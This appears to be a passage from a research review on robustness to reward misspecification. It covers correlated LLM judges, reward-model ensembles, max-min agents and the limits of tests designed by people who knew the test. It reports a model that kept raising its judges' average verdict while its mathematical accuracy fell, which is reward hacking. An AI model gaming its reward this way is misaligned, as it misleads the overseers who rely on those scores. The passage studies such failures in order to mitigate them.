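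Judges from different developers can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that trained on the average verdict of four models from four families. Its mathematical accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising. Using the minimum verdict instead of the average might have limited the damage if even one judge had dissented.

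The RLHF test of the correlated-reward method also included an ensemble of five reward models. Under the intended reward, the reference policy scored 15.97, the agent trained on the ensemble's average 16.12, the max-min agent 16.32 and ORPO 16.51, although the ensemble-average agent scored highest on the designed reward. Penalties for departing from familiar behavior seem to help with errors that an ensemble can't detect, because they apply even when all its members agree. As with lava, they also discourage good departures.

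### Sets chosen by people who knew the test

In all of these studies, the people who chose the agent's set of rewards or worlds also knew how they would test it. A designer who has never thought about a hazard such as lava doesn't have that advantage. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the same two kinds of world as the test. The correlated-reward experiments used environments with well-known flaws, and every one supplied a reference policy that already behaved tolerably.

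Most of the environments are also small. The infra-Bayesian agent has only two arms and can't change its situation, so the experiment can't show whether its caution would grow or fade over a long task. The ensemble studies use language models that are tiny by current standards, and they usually use other reward models in place of human preferences.

An experiment in Traffic and Pandemic comes closest to testing an unforeseen feature. It used a variant of the correlated-reward method in which the agent knows which features appear in the designed reward and plans against the worst weighting of them. When agents were evaluated on those features alone, this agent was the only one whose worst case was above the reference policy's, by 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. But the intended reward included a feature that the agent's set left out, which was commute time in Traffic and political cost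 in Pandemic. When the agent was evaluated on the intended reward's features, its worst case fell to $-0.12$ in Traffic and $-0.17$ in Pandemic.

The general max-min agent's set didn't depend on a list of features, and its worst cases stayed at about $-0.06$ in Traffic and $-1.11$ in Pandemic. The narrower set therefore gave a guarantee only while its list of features was complete, though in Pandemic the agent that used it still had a better worst case than the general agent. The researchers also knew which feature was missing. In a harder test, one team would build the set of rewards, and a second team would then choose a feature that the first had never considered.
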